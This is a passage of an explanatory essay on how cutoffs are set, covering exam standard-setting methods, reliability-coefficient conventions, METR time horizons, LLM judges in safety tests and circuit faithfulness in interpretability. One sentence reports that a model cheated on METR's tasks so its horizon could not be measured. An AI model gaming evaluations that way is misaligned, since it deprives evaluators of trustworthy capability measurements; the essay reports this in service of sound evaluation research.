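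Raising the required success rate raises the cutoff if the bookmark stays where it is. In the simplest statistical model of test answers, a candidate needs four times the odds of success to have an 80% chance on an item instead of a 50% chance. Judges who understood this effect would compensate by marking an easier item. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council tried rates of 50%, 67% and 80% with different groups of judges when it set levels for adult literacy. The judges did not compensate fully, so higher rates led to higher cutoffs.

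In the contrasting-groups method, the judges assess people instead of items. Teachers who know the candidates sort them into competent and not competent without seeing their scores, and the organisers plot the distribution of scores for each group. Placing the cutoff where the two curves cross misclassifies the fewest people. A board that considers one kind of error worse can move the cutoff to make that error less frequent, as in the cost-ratio rule.

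The Dutch psychologist Willem Hofstee proposed a compromise between the standard that judges want and the number of failures they will tolerate. Each judge states the lowest and highest acceptable cutoff and the lowest and highest acceptable failure rate. Suppose the cutoffs average 50 and 60 marks and the failure rates average 5% and 25%. The organisers draw a line from 50 marks and 25% failures to 60 marks and 5% failures, and the cutoff is where this line meets the actual results. If 15% of candidates score below 55, the cutoff is 55. If a stronger group takes the same test and only 11% score below 57, the cutoff rises to 57.

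A rule that allowed only a certain share of models to exceed a limit would be dangerous in AI testing. The limit would rise as models improved, although a model with a given score could do as much harm as before.

Researchers have found that different methods can produce very different cutoffs for the same test. In 1976 Barbara Andrew and James Hecht had two groups of judges set a passing score by two item-based methods. The groups agreed closely when they used the same method, but one method required correct answers to about two-thirds of the items and the other to just under half. Richard Jaeger reviewed 32 such comparisons in 1989, and in the median case the highest cutoff was about one and a half times the lowest. Agreement within or even between panels is therefore weak evidence that a cutoff is right, because judges who follow the same instructions may share the same error.

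### Glass's charge and Kane's answer

In *Standards and Criteria* (1978), the educational researcher Gene Glass argued that every known way of deriving a passing score was either "blatantly arbitrary" or began from arbitrary premises. Skills vary by degree, and Glass saw no point at which incompetence turns into competence. Experts who look for one will each put it somewhere different. Glass accepted that people sometimes have to make arbitrary decisions, but preferred to judge schools by whether their results were improving or getting worse, which doesn't require a cutoff.

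James Popham replied in the same journal issue that "arbitrary" can mean either capricious or dependent on someone's judgement. Speed limits are arbitrary in the second sense. Driving doesn't become dangerous at exactly 30 miles an hour, but a council that has studied accident records has a better reason for choosing 30 than one that picked the number at random. Ronald Hambleton added that teachers have to decide whether a pupil is ready to move on, even if theory provides no natural dividing line.

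These replies show that a panel's choice can be reasonable, but not how to tell whether a particular choice is. Michael Kane addressed that problem in *Validating the Performance Standards Associated with Passing Scores* (1994). He distinguished the passing score, a point on the scale, from the performance standard, the level of performance that is adequate for some purpose. Anyone who defends a passing score has to defend the descriptive assumption that people who reach the score have met the standard, and the policy assumption that the standard suits the decision the board has to make.

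Kane's distinction is close to the one between a cutoff and a capability threshold, and it helps separate two problems in Anthropic's policy. When the company judged that Claude Opus 4.5 had not crossed a threshold despite scoring just above the cutoff, it rejected the descriptive assumption. When it decided that its original threshold for autonomous replication did not call for stronger safeguards, it dropped the policy assumption. A virologist could help with the first problem but has no special authority over the second.

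Kane described three sources of evidence:

- Procedural evidence concerns how the board ran the process, including how it chose and trained the judges and whether they understood the task.
- Internal evidence concerns consistency, such as whether a second panel would arrive at a similar score.
- External evidence comes from comparisons with other information, such as another method or candidates' later performance at work.

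None of this proves that a passing score is correct. A board can only rule out particular reasons for thinking the score is wrong, and the external comparisons usually involve someone's judgement too.

### The dispute over the US national assessment

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils and reports how many reach the Basic, Proficient and Advanced levels. Its governing board began setting the cutoffs for these levels in 1990, using a modified Angoff method. The board hired Daniel Stufflebeam, Richard Jaeger and Michael Scriven to evaluate the work. They criticised it severely, and in 1991 the board ended their contract.

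Other reviewers reached similar conclusions. In 1993 a National Academy of Education panel reported that the Angoff procedure was "fundamentally flawed" because it gave judges a nearly impossible mental task. One sign was that the judges' estimates implied different cutoffs for multiple-choice questions and written answers, although both cutoffs were meant to represent the same level of ability. A National Research Council committee made the same criticism in *Grading the Nation's Report Card* in 1999. It also thought the results were implausible, because American fourth-graders had come near the top of an international science test, yet NAEP put only 29% at Proficient or above.

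Hambleton and ten colleagues argued in a 2000 rebuttal that the committee's account was one-sided and out of date. They pointed out that the judges had said in questionnaires that they understood the task and were confident in the results. This is procedural evidence in Kane's sense, but it's weak, since people can be confident about wrong estimates. The science comparison isn't decisive either, because a high international rank shows that American pupils did better than most, and most pupils everywhere may still have known less science than the board wanted.

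Much of the dispute was about policy. The board intended Proficient to mean solid command of challenging material, but many readers took it to mean "at grade level" and concluded that most American children were behind. Refining the Angoff method could not have prevented that misunderstanding.

In 2017 a National Academies committee reviewed the cutoffs again and found that the levels were still officially on trial, a quarter of a century after the board had introduced them. It recommended checking again whether the verbal descriptions matched the tests, but advised against moving the cutoffs, partly because people had become used to following trends against them. A fixed cutoff can evidently become useful, mainly for tracking change, even if experts never agree that it was right. This doesn't help much with AI, where a developer has to decide whether to release one particular model.

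### The required success rate in AI tests

Like the designers of a Bookmark panel, AI evaluators choose a success rate when they turn a set of results into a level of ability. In *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, proposes grouping tasks by difficulty, plotting the model's success rate for each group and finding where the curve falls below a rate chosen in advance, such as 10%. Irregular accepts that this discards information but says that decision-makers often need a single number.

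Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of tasks at difficulty level 2, 60% at level 3, 25% at level 4 and 5% at level 5. If the required success rate is 10%, its capability level is about 4.8, compared with 3.3 if the required rate is 50% and 2.3 if it is 80%.

METR's time horizons work in a similar way. METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from how long a task takes a human expert, then finds the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80% (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, used the 50% horizon as its main measure, and estimated it at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

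Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes newer values from METR's data file, which METR last updated in May 2026. These values are based on a larger set of tasks than METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) | 10.3 |
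| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9 to 11.6) | 90 minutes (52 to 159) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 minutes (24 to 109) | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6 to 6.7) | 5.6 |

If a developer set the cutoff at an eight-hour working day, two of these models would exceed it at 50% and none would at 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 was in the middle of Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour checkpoint range at 50% and well below it at 80%. Choosing 50% or 80% can also change which model looks more capable. Claude Opus 4.6 is ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50% and behind it at 80%, though the intervals overlap so much that neither ranking is reliable.

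METR currently estimates that horizons double about every 129 days. At that pace, a ratio of 4.3 corresponds to about nine months of progress and a ratio of 10.3 to about fourteen. If a developer required a success rate of 80% instead of 50%, its models would therefore cross a given limit roughly a year later, even if the wording of its policy stayed the same.

Using Irregular's 10% success rate would instead lengthen the horizon. If METR's curve for Mythos Preview held for much longer tasks, the 10% horizon would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. That figure is an extrapolation, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Horizons at very high success rates are also hard to measure. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about three and a half minutes, but METR declines to publish such figures because they would require many more tasks, most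 of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

The appropriate success rate depends on the danger. A company that wants to hand research over to a model without checking its work needs one that nearly always succeeds. A hacker who can try again after every failure can use a much less reliable model, but retrying helps more on some tasks than others. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help mainly on the tasks with mixed results.

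The 80% figures are also less firmly established than the 50% ones. A reply to the LessWrong forum post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, apparently written by someone at METR, explains that the 80% figure began as an afterthought and that METR reads it off the curve it has already fitted. The updated post argues that the published 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten. The 50% figures depend on modelling choices too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

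The time humans take to complete a task is also an uneven scale of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If a developer set a cutoff at 10 minutes, a trivial improvement could move a model past it.

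The strongest models of late 2026 are missing from the table. METR could not produce a reliable horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the model cheated on tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### What a borderline dangerous model would be

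A time horizon or capability level is only a score, so someone still has to decide which value is dangerous. An Angoff panel would imagine a model that only just needs stronger safeguards and estimate its chance of solving each task. Medical examiners have taught hundreds of students who barely passed, but no one has comparable experience with models that were barely dangerous, and the models change every few months.

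The panel may not even be able to describe such a model consistently. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, asks what it would mean if the chess computer Deep Blue could beat a world champion but lose to an amateur. Language models have similarly uneven abilities. Two models might be equally useful to an attacker yet solve different tasks, so the panel would have no single set of probabilities to estimate. The Bookmark method would also be hard to apply, because an order of difficulty that holds for people, or for last year's models, may not hold for the next model.

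Adding up the estimates is also a problem because it lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Suppose a hacking test has ten tasks each in phishing, breaking into a computer and moving through a network. One model solves 10, 5 and 0 of them, and another solves 5 of each. Both score 15, but only the second has shown it can do every part of an attack. Testing specialists call a rule "compensatory" if it uses the total and "conjunctive" if it sets a minimum for each part. Irregular in effect combines the two ideas by treating a model as posing a particular threat if it meets every requirement in at least one of several sets, each of which would be enough to carry out the attack.

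Some critics of the Angoff method would have judges say what every candidate must be able to do, instead of guessing what a borderline candidate would do. A panel of security experts could similarly list the steps an attacker can't do without and the success rate that would make each step worth attempting. They can answer this better because they know a good deal about attacks, but may never have seen a borderline dangerous model.

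The contrasting-groups method would need models already known to be dangerous or harmless, and developers have few of either. As a rough substitute, some developers compare models with human experts and novices. But Burden warns that a test that is valid for people may not be valid for AI. A novice who answers virology questions as well as an expert has probably also learned some laboratory judgement, while a model may have learned only what is in textbooks.

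No developer or evaluator appears to have published a formal standard setting for an AI safety test, with a named panel, recorded judgements on each task and an estimate of the error in the cutoff. The nearest use of these methods is in tests of people. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how well employees work with an AI assistant. It sets out the Angoff formula and uses a similar imaginary figure, a competent person working without AI, to decide which mistakes count as serious failures. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6 collected expert judgements of an AI model, but the employees judged the model as a whole, after its test results were known.

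Such a process would cost a developer little compared with a laboratory trial. The developer could have two panels, each of a dozen outside specialists, set cutoffs separately before the model was tested, and then publish both. If the cutoffs were far apart, readers would learn that the experts don't agree on what the capability threshold means, which they couldn't learn from a single cutoff. Agreement would be less informative, as it was for Andrew and Hecht's judges, and the developer would still have chosen the experts, the tasks and the instructions.

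## Where the conventional reliability cutoffs come from

If two panels set passing scores separately, someone still has to decide how much agreement between them is enough. The same question arises when several people grade a model's answers, or when a developer uses one language model to grade another. Researchers usually summarise the consistency of scores or ratings in a reliability coefficient and compare it with a conventional cutoff. The table gives four common conventions. (Neither of the alphas in it is the error rate that researchers also call alpha.)

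| Coefficient | What it measures | Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha | How consistently the items in a test vary together | 0.70 or more is acceptable |
| Cohen's kappa | How far two raters' labels agree beyond chance | 0.21–0.40 is fair, 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial, anything higher almost perfect |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Agreement beyond chance among any number of raters, even if some ratings are missing | 0.80 or more is reliable; 0.667 to 0.80 supports tentative conclusions |
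| Intraclass correlation | The share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated | Below 0.50 is poor, 0.50–0.75 moderate, 0.75–0.90 good, anything higher excellent |

### What Nunnally wrote about 0.70

Researchers who give a source for 0.70 usually cite *Psychometric Theory*, a textbook by Jum Nunnally. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006) checked that citation against the book in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*. In the 1978 edition, Nunnally accepted 0.70 only for the early stages of research, where a modest instrument "saves time and energy". He recommended 0.80 for basic research, and at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95 when important decisions depended on one person's score. The passage doesn't mention Cronbach's alpha or any other specific coefficient. The 1967 edition gave ".60 or .50" for early research, which Nunnally later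 raised to 0.70 while leaving the rest of the passage much the same.

Lance and colleagues found 90 citations of the 1978 edition of Nunnally's book in 11 journals between 2000 and 2004. Forty cited it to support the 0.70 cutoff, and 26 of those came from basic or applied research, where Nunnally had recommended at least 0.80. Only four concerned early research or the development of a new scale. Baguley (2008) compares the process to Chinese whispers, with early authors citing the book accurately and later ones citing it without reading it. The rule is now influential enough that published alphas cluster at 0.70.

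The 0.70 cutoff also spread to r_wg, an index of how closely the members of a group agree, which researchers use to help decide whether to average their answers. Lance and colleagues traced its use there to a 1987 telephone call and a 1988 book chapter that nobody seemed to have cited. The 1990 paper that reported the call added that 0.70 was also Nunnally's figure, although Nunnally had been writing about a different property. On two later versions of the index, people who answer at random score 0.50.

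### Two neurologists and a study of television violence

The labels for kappa come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* by Landis and Koch (1977). They called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted the same patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists agreed on 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients, giving kappas of 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair". *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics text from the University of York, also prints a 1991 version by Altman, in which a kappa of 0.15 is "poor" instead of "slight" and 0.70 is "good" instead of "substantial".

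Klaus Krippendorff developed his coefficient, alpha, for a study of violence on American television in the late 1960s, because coders often disagreed about whether a programme contained any. A Dutch colleague ran an offhand experiment to find out how high reliability had to be (Krippendorff and Pooley, 2023, *Oral History of Klaus Krippendorff*). Coders who knew no Dutch classified characters using Dutch words that had no English equivalent, and their alpha was 0.44. Krippendorff suspected that the sounds of the words had given the coders some clues, and concluded that data with an alpha of 0.44, which is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, were uninterpretable.

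The experiment is a reason to distrust a reliability of 0.44, but it doesn't explain why the cutoff should be 0.80. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta trace that figure to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook about practice in content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and broadcasts. He wrote that correlations between two coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is below 0.80. In 1996, Carletta brought the rule to computational linguistics, where researchers mostly use coded data to train classifiers.

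By 2008 Carletta was warning against relying on the 0.80 cutoff. She and Reidsma simulated 3,000 examples with known labels, added coding errors and trained a classifier on the result. Random errors had little effect on the classifier, but when the simulated coders overused one label, the classifier learned to overuse it too, so its score against their labels was too high. This could happen even with a kappa above 0.80 if the real pattern in the data was weak. Krippendorff had already cautioned that his rule assumes disagreements are random.

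The bands for the intraclass correlation, which researchers also use for automated explanations of a model's inner workings, are a rule of thumb from a 2016 guideline by Terry Koo and Mae Li. They advised readers to apply the bands to the whole 95% confidence interval. An estimate of 0.80 with an interval from 0.60 to 0.88 would therefore count as "moderate to good".

### Why one cutoff can't suit every use

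Nunnally set different standards because the same measurement error does different amounts of damage in different uses. The standard error of measurement is roughly how far a person's score tends to be from their true score, the average they would get over many repetitions of the test. It equals

standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability).

With a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of measurement is 3.2 points at a reliability of 0.90 and 5.5 points at 0.70. The third column of the table shows how often someone whose true score is 5 points below the cutoff would score above it, if the errors are normally distributed.

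Measurement error also weakens correlations. If two measures have the same reliability, the observed correlation between them is the true correlation multiplied by that reliability. The last two columns show roughly how many people a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.50.

| Reliability | Standard error of measurement | Chance of a score above the cutoff | Observed correlation | People needed |
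|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5.5 | 18% | 0.35 | 62 |
| 0.80 | 4.5 | 13% | 0.40 | 47 |
| 0.90 | 3.2 | 6% | 0.45 | 37 |
| 0.95 | 2.2 | 1.3% | 0.48 | 33 |

A researcher with an unreliable test can compensate by recruiting 62 people instead of 37. Testing more candidates doesn't help an examination board, because it doesn't make any individual score more accurate. A developer deciding whether to release a particular model also needs an accurate individual score, so a reliability of 0.70 would be a poor standard for a safety test even if it were a good one for psychology.

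The coefficient also depends on which models are tested, even if the test measures each of them equally precisely. Suppose a test has a standard error of measurement of about 5.5 points. Its reliability is 0.70 for a group of models whose scores have a standard deviation of 10. If the developer adds some much weaker and much stronger models, raising the standard deviation to 20, the reliability rises to about 0.93. For a group of closely matched models with a standard deviation of 6, it is only 0.17.

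Whether grades meet a reliability cutoff also depends on how many raters are averaged. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, used language models to judge how well documents answered search queries, and checked the results against grades from 46 people. Krippendorff's alpha for one person's grade was 0.571, which is too low by Krippendorff's standard. The intraclass correlation for a panel's average grade was 0.802, which is "good" by Koo and Li's standard. The two figures are consistent, because averaging k raters with independent errors raises a reliability of r to kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), which is 0.80 for three raters and r = 0.571. Only a study that uses panel averages can rely on the higher figure.

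### Krippendorff's cutoffs applied to 46 models

In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) asked 46 language models, some of them the same model at different settings, to identify the main need in each of 150 synthetic interviews with refugees. They compared the answers with a human standard and, using Krippendorff's cutoffs (rounded to 0.80 and 0.67), classed 32 models as reliable, six as tentative and eight as unreliable.

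The text puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning in the tentative group, with an alpha of 0.651, and a version of Gemma 4 in the unreliable group, with a higher alpha of 0.664. Both values are below the lower cutoff of 0.67, so both models should be in the unreliable group. The misclassification hardly matters, because with 150 interviews the 95% interval around either value would run from roughly 0.57 to 0.74, which includes the cutoff.

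### Rare answers

Different coefficients can also give very different results for the same ratings. Schmidt and colleagues' annotators judged whether each document fully resolved the query, and said yes 11.8% of the time. Kappa for these answers was 0.41, while Gwet's AC1 was 0.85.

Both coefficients have the form (A − C)/(1 − C), where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. Here A was about 88%. Kappa treats chance agreement as what two raters would reach if each said yes at random with probability p, the overall share of yes answers:

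C = p² + (1 − p)².

With p at 11.8%, the agreement expected by chance (C) is 79%, because two people who nearly always say no will usually agree. That leaves 21 points for agreement beyond chance, and the annotators achieved 9 of them. AC1 assumes that raters agree by chance only when they are guessing, and that they seldom guess when nearly all the answers are the same. Its formula, C = 2p(1 − p), gives 21%. A third coefficient, PABAK, always sets C at 50%.

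| Coefficient | Agreement expected by chance | Value | Landis and Koch's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 79% | 0.41 | moderate |
| PABAK | 50% | 0.76 | substantial |
| AC1 | 21% | 0.85 | almost perfect |

The underlying counts are easier to interpret. For every 1,000 pairs of answers, both annotators said no about 821 times, both said yes 57 times, and they disagreed 122 times. The other annotator agreed with 93% of one annotator's no answers but only 48% of the yes answers. If "yes" meant "this response is harmful", a second judge would clear about half of the responses that the first had flagged, and a safety team would get little warning of this from an AC1 of 0.85.

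Kappa has the opposite weakness, because it can fall even when the judges are no less accurate. Suppose two judges each catch 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, with independent errors. If half the answers are harmful, kappa is 0.72 and AC1 is 0.73. If 1% are harmful, kappa drops to 0.13 and AC1 rises to 0.89. The low kappa is still informative, since only 15% of the answers each judge flags would be harmful. But a developer who required a kappa of 0.60 would accept these judges on the first set of answers and reject them on the second.

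Researchers disagree about which coefficient to use. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) compares GPT-4o's judgements of search results with people's and uses AC1, because kappa fell towards zero wherever one label dominated. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations that favour AC1, but also Vach and Gerke's warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is measured. Kappa and AC1 can also move in opposite directions. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four language-model systems looked for a type of loan condition in company filings. Changing which documents were included made positive answers more common, and for all six pairs of systems kappa rose slightly while AC1 fell slightly.

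#### Model judges in safety tests

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge another model's answers to requests for financial advice, hiring decisions and the like. They checked whether each judge gave the same verdict on an answer in English and in five translations. When judging whether an answer was a refusal, one judge, Command-A, gave the same verdict across languages 99.89% of the time, yet its Krippendorff's alpha was 0.00.

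A single odd verdict would produce exactly these figures. The judge gave 1,800 verdicts, one for each of 300 answers in each of six languages. If only one was "refusal", 5 of the 15 pairs of verdicts on that answer would disagree, which is 0.11% of all 4,500 pairs. Chance would produce the same amount of disagreement, so alpha is zero. GPT-4o-Mini always gave the same verdict, so it had no alpha, because the formula would divide by zero. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that such high raw agreement reflects how common one label is, not how reliable the judge is. But an alpha of zero doesn't show that the judge is unreliable either, because the answers included too few refusals to test whether it would recognise them consistently.

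Alpha was more useful when the judges rated whether the English answers were safe. They agreed with one another 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 had labelled most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that such advice was inappropriate for a language model, while the other judges labelled fewer of them unsafe. On requests involving violence and other overt harms, agreement was 92% and alpha was 0.60. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend publishing both raw agreement and a coefficient that corrects for chance. Safety testers could also report agreement on the rare label separately and add more examples with that label.

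None of these figures can reveal an error that all the judges share. In the study of company filings, a standard statistical model put the chance that a unanimous "no" was wrong at less than 1 in 10,000. But the model used only the systems' answers, which look the same whether all four are right or have made the same mistake.

### When a convention is good enough

Conventions save researchers from working out the consequences of error for each study, and they make results easier to compare. Hayes and Krippendorff argued for a standard coefficient partly for these reasons in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, because the number of rival measures left researchers confused about which to choose. Even Baguley, who considers every such number wrong, accepts that simple rules can be useful.

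This defence works best when the studies use the same coefficient for the same purpose, on data with a similar mix of labels. A field can then learn from experience how to interpret a given value. According to a chapter on benchmarks from AgreeStat, standards can be expected to differ between fields for that reason. The defence is also stronger when a mistake would do little harm. Marston and colleagues' comparison meets most of these conditions. Every model coded the same interviews, and the 0.80 cutoff served mainly to choose models for closer study, so excluding a good model by mistake would have done little harm.

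The closer study was still necessary. Four of the selected models had the same alpha, 0.899, but one chose a need unrelated to the interview in 1.3% of its answers and another in only 0.2%. An aid agency would care about that difference, because such an error could send help to the wrong place.

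## Cutoffs in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model arrives at its answers. They use cutoffs both to build their explanations and to decide which ones are good. The two main things they judge are circuits and features. A circuit is a subset of a model's internal connections that researchers say produces a particular behaviour. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that responds to certain inputs, such as text about zinc. A language model can write a short explanation of what the feature responds to. Unlike in a dangerous-capability test, a high score is a pass, and the main error to avoid is trusting a wrong explanation.

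### How faithful a circuit has to be

Much of the research on circuits uses GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and one simple task. The model has to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left the office, Tom gave the keys to", where the right answer is "Anna". Researchers divide the model into 156 components, linked by 32,491 connections called edges.

To find a circuit, they estimate how much each edge matters by replacing the signal it carries with the signal from an altered sentence. They keep the edges that matter most, replace the signals on all the others and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, define this faithfulness as

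(circuit − empty)/(full model − empty),

where each term is the strength of the preference for the right name over the wrong one, and "empty" means that every signal has been replaced. If the preference is 3 for the full model, −1 for the empty one and 2.2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 3.2/4, or 80%. According to Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, researchers generally keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target of at least 80%.

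The score depends heavily on how researchers replace the signals. The best-known circuit for the names task originally scored 87%, but Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that other reasonable procedures put it above 100% or below 0%. They argue that the procedure partly defines the task. If researchers replace signals with zeros, the circuit has to include the parts that detect that a name should come next. If they use averages from similar sentences, that information is still available, and the circuit only has to pick the right name. A cutoff of 80% therefore sets a different requirement under each procedure.

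The choice of cutoff can also reverse a comparison. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained one copy of GPT-2 small normally and another to withstand small adversarial changes to its inputs, then compared the sizes of their circuits for the names task.

| Faithfulness required | Edges needed, normal training | Edges needed, robust training |
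|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Depending on the row, the normally trained model's circuit is half the size of the other model's, the same size or eight times as large. Elimadi tested only certain sizes, so the matches are approximate. Elimadi also doesn't count anything below 85% as a circuit, though other researchers might accept 80%.

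Reaching the cutoff doesn't show that a circuit is the right one. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object was in which box. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. A circuit found from addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, so the mixed circuit apparently combined two mechanisms and still scored well. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size, using four search methods. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score matched the full model's answers less often on new prompts. Some of these reversals may arise because the faithfulness score compared whole probability distributions, while the check on new prompts counted only matching answers.

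### One model, nine descriptions

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether circuits could support the description of a system's "general logic" that the EU's AI Act requires from providers of high-risk systems. Such a description is of little use to a regulator if a second competent analyst, using the same model and software, would write a different one.

Mahale varied seven choices on the names task in GPT-2 small, taking every option from published work:

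- the method of scoring edges (7 options)
- what replaces the signals outside the circuit (7)
- how to alter the sentences (4)
- the measure of performance (4)
- the cutoff that decides the circuit's size (3)
- the wording of the prompts (2)
- the random sample of prompts (5).

Some options are incompatible, which left 18,480 planned combinations. One scoring method crashed every time, reducing these to 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the cutoff, and the other 7,561 each produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into one of nine statements about whether it was mainly in the model's early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed.

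The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the combinations. The second most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5% and contradicts the first about where the behaviour arises. Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. This figure is roughly one minus the sum of the squared shares, and it could not have exceeded 89% with nine statements. Mahale then tried several ways of making the comparison more lenient.

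| What Mahale compared | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All combinations | 73.2% |
| Combinations with the same measure of performance | 59.4% |
| Statements about location only | 57.3% |
| Circuits with the same number of edges | 27.5% |
| Circuits with the same number of edges, location only | 27.1% |
| Random sets of edges, compared at the same sizes | 42.3% |

Every figure is above 20%, the limit Mahale set before running the experiment. The performance measure mattered more than any other single choice, but standardising it still left most pairs in disagreement.

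Real circuits received different statements less often than random sets of edges of the same size (27.5% against 42.3%), so they carry information about the model. But the 27.5% averages two very different groups. Circuits with 5,000 edges or more always received the same statement, and so did random sets that large, because they touch nearly every component. Among circuits with 2,000 edges or fewer, two of the same size received different statements about 45% of the time. The large circuits also accounted for most of the 41.1% share for the most common statement. Much of the agreement that Mahale found therefore provides little information about the model.

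Mahale also reports that the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined edges. Differences in size explain part of this. The two most common sizes were 10 and 10,000 edges, and about 18% of pairs had one circuit of each size. Such a pair can share at most 0.1% of its combined edges, even if the larger circuit contains the smaller.

#### Different edges, same mechanism?

Two circuits can have different edges and still do the same thing, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* when they varied the inputs but kept the task the same. If this were true of Mahale's circuits, the different statements would describe the same mechanism. Mahale therefore checked whether the circuits got the same examples right. They agreed on 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, which means almost no agreement beyond chance.

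This answer is weaker than it looks. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and these got about half the examples right on a task that the full model nearly always gets right. Two circuits that can't do the task will seldom agree beyond chance, whatever mechanism they came from. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, and kappa is hard to interpret when one outcome is so rare. The result does suggest that Mahale's rule admitted many poor circuits. Each option came from published work, but an analyst who required 80% faithfulness would presumably have rejected some combinations of those options.

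Mahale's pool also mixes procedures that, according to Miller and colleagues, are used to answer different questions, and analysts who answer different questions aren't contradicting each other. But holding constant what replaces the signals lowered the disagreement only from 73% to 70%, so the mix of procedures can't be the main cause.

#### An acceptance rule for regulators

Mahale proposes that a regulator accept a statement only if a large enough share of defensible combinations produce it. The leading statement, which 41% of combinations produce, fails at all three levels Mahale tested (80%, 90% and 95%). This rule is itself a cutoff, and Mahale doesn't derive any of the levels from the consequences of a wrong description. The 80% level is also inconsistent with the earlier 20% limit on disagreement. If 80% of combinations produced one statement and the rest all produced another, the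 first would pass, but two randomly chosen combinations would disagree 32% of the time.

The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale draws no conclusion about larger models. Mahale had published a plan to repeat the study on another small model, Pythia-160m, but had not yet done so.

### Noise and real differences

Other researchers have changed one thing at a time, which makes it easier to see why circuits vary. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They drew new samples from the same data 100 times, repeated the search each time, and measured the overlap between each pair of circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap across three models and three tasks was 0.56, which means that two circuits of 100 edges each would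 share about 72.

Circuits differ between samples partly because of the cutoff on edges. Even when Méloux and colleagues measured each edge's effect exactly, it typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average, and the faster methods that most researchers use added more noise. An edge near the cutoff can therefore drop out of the circuit in the next sample even though its score has barely changed.

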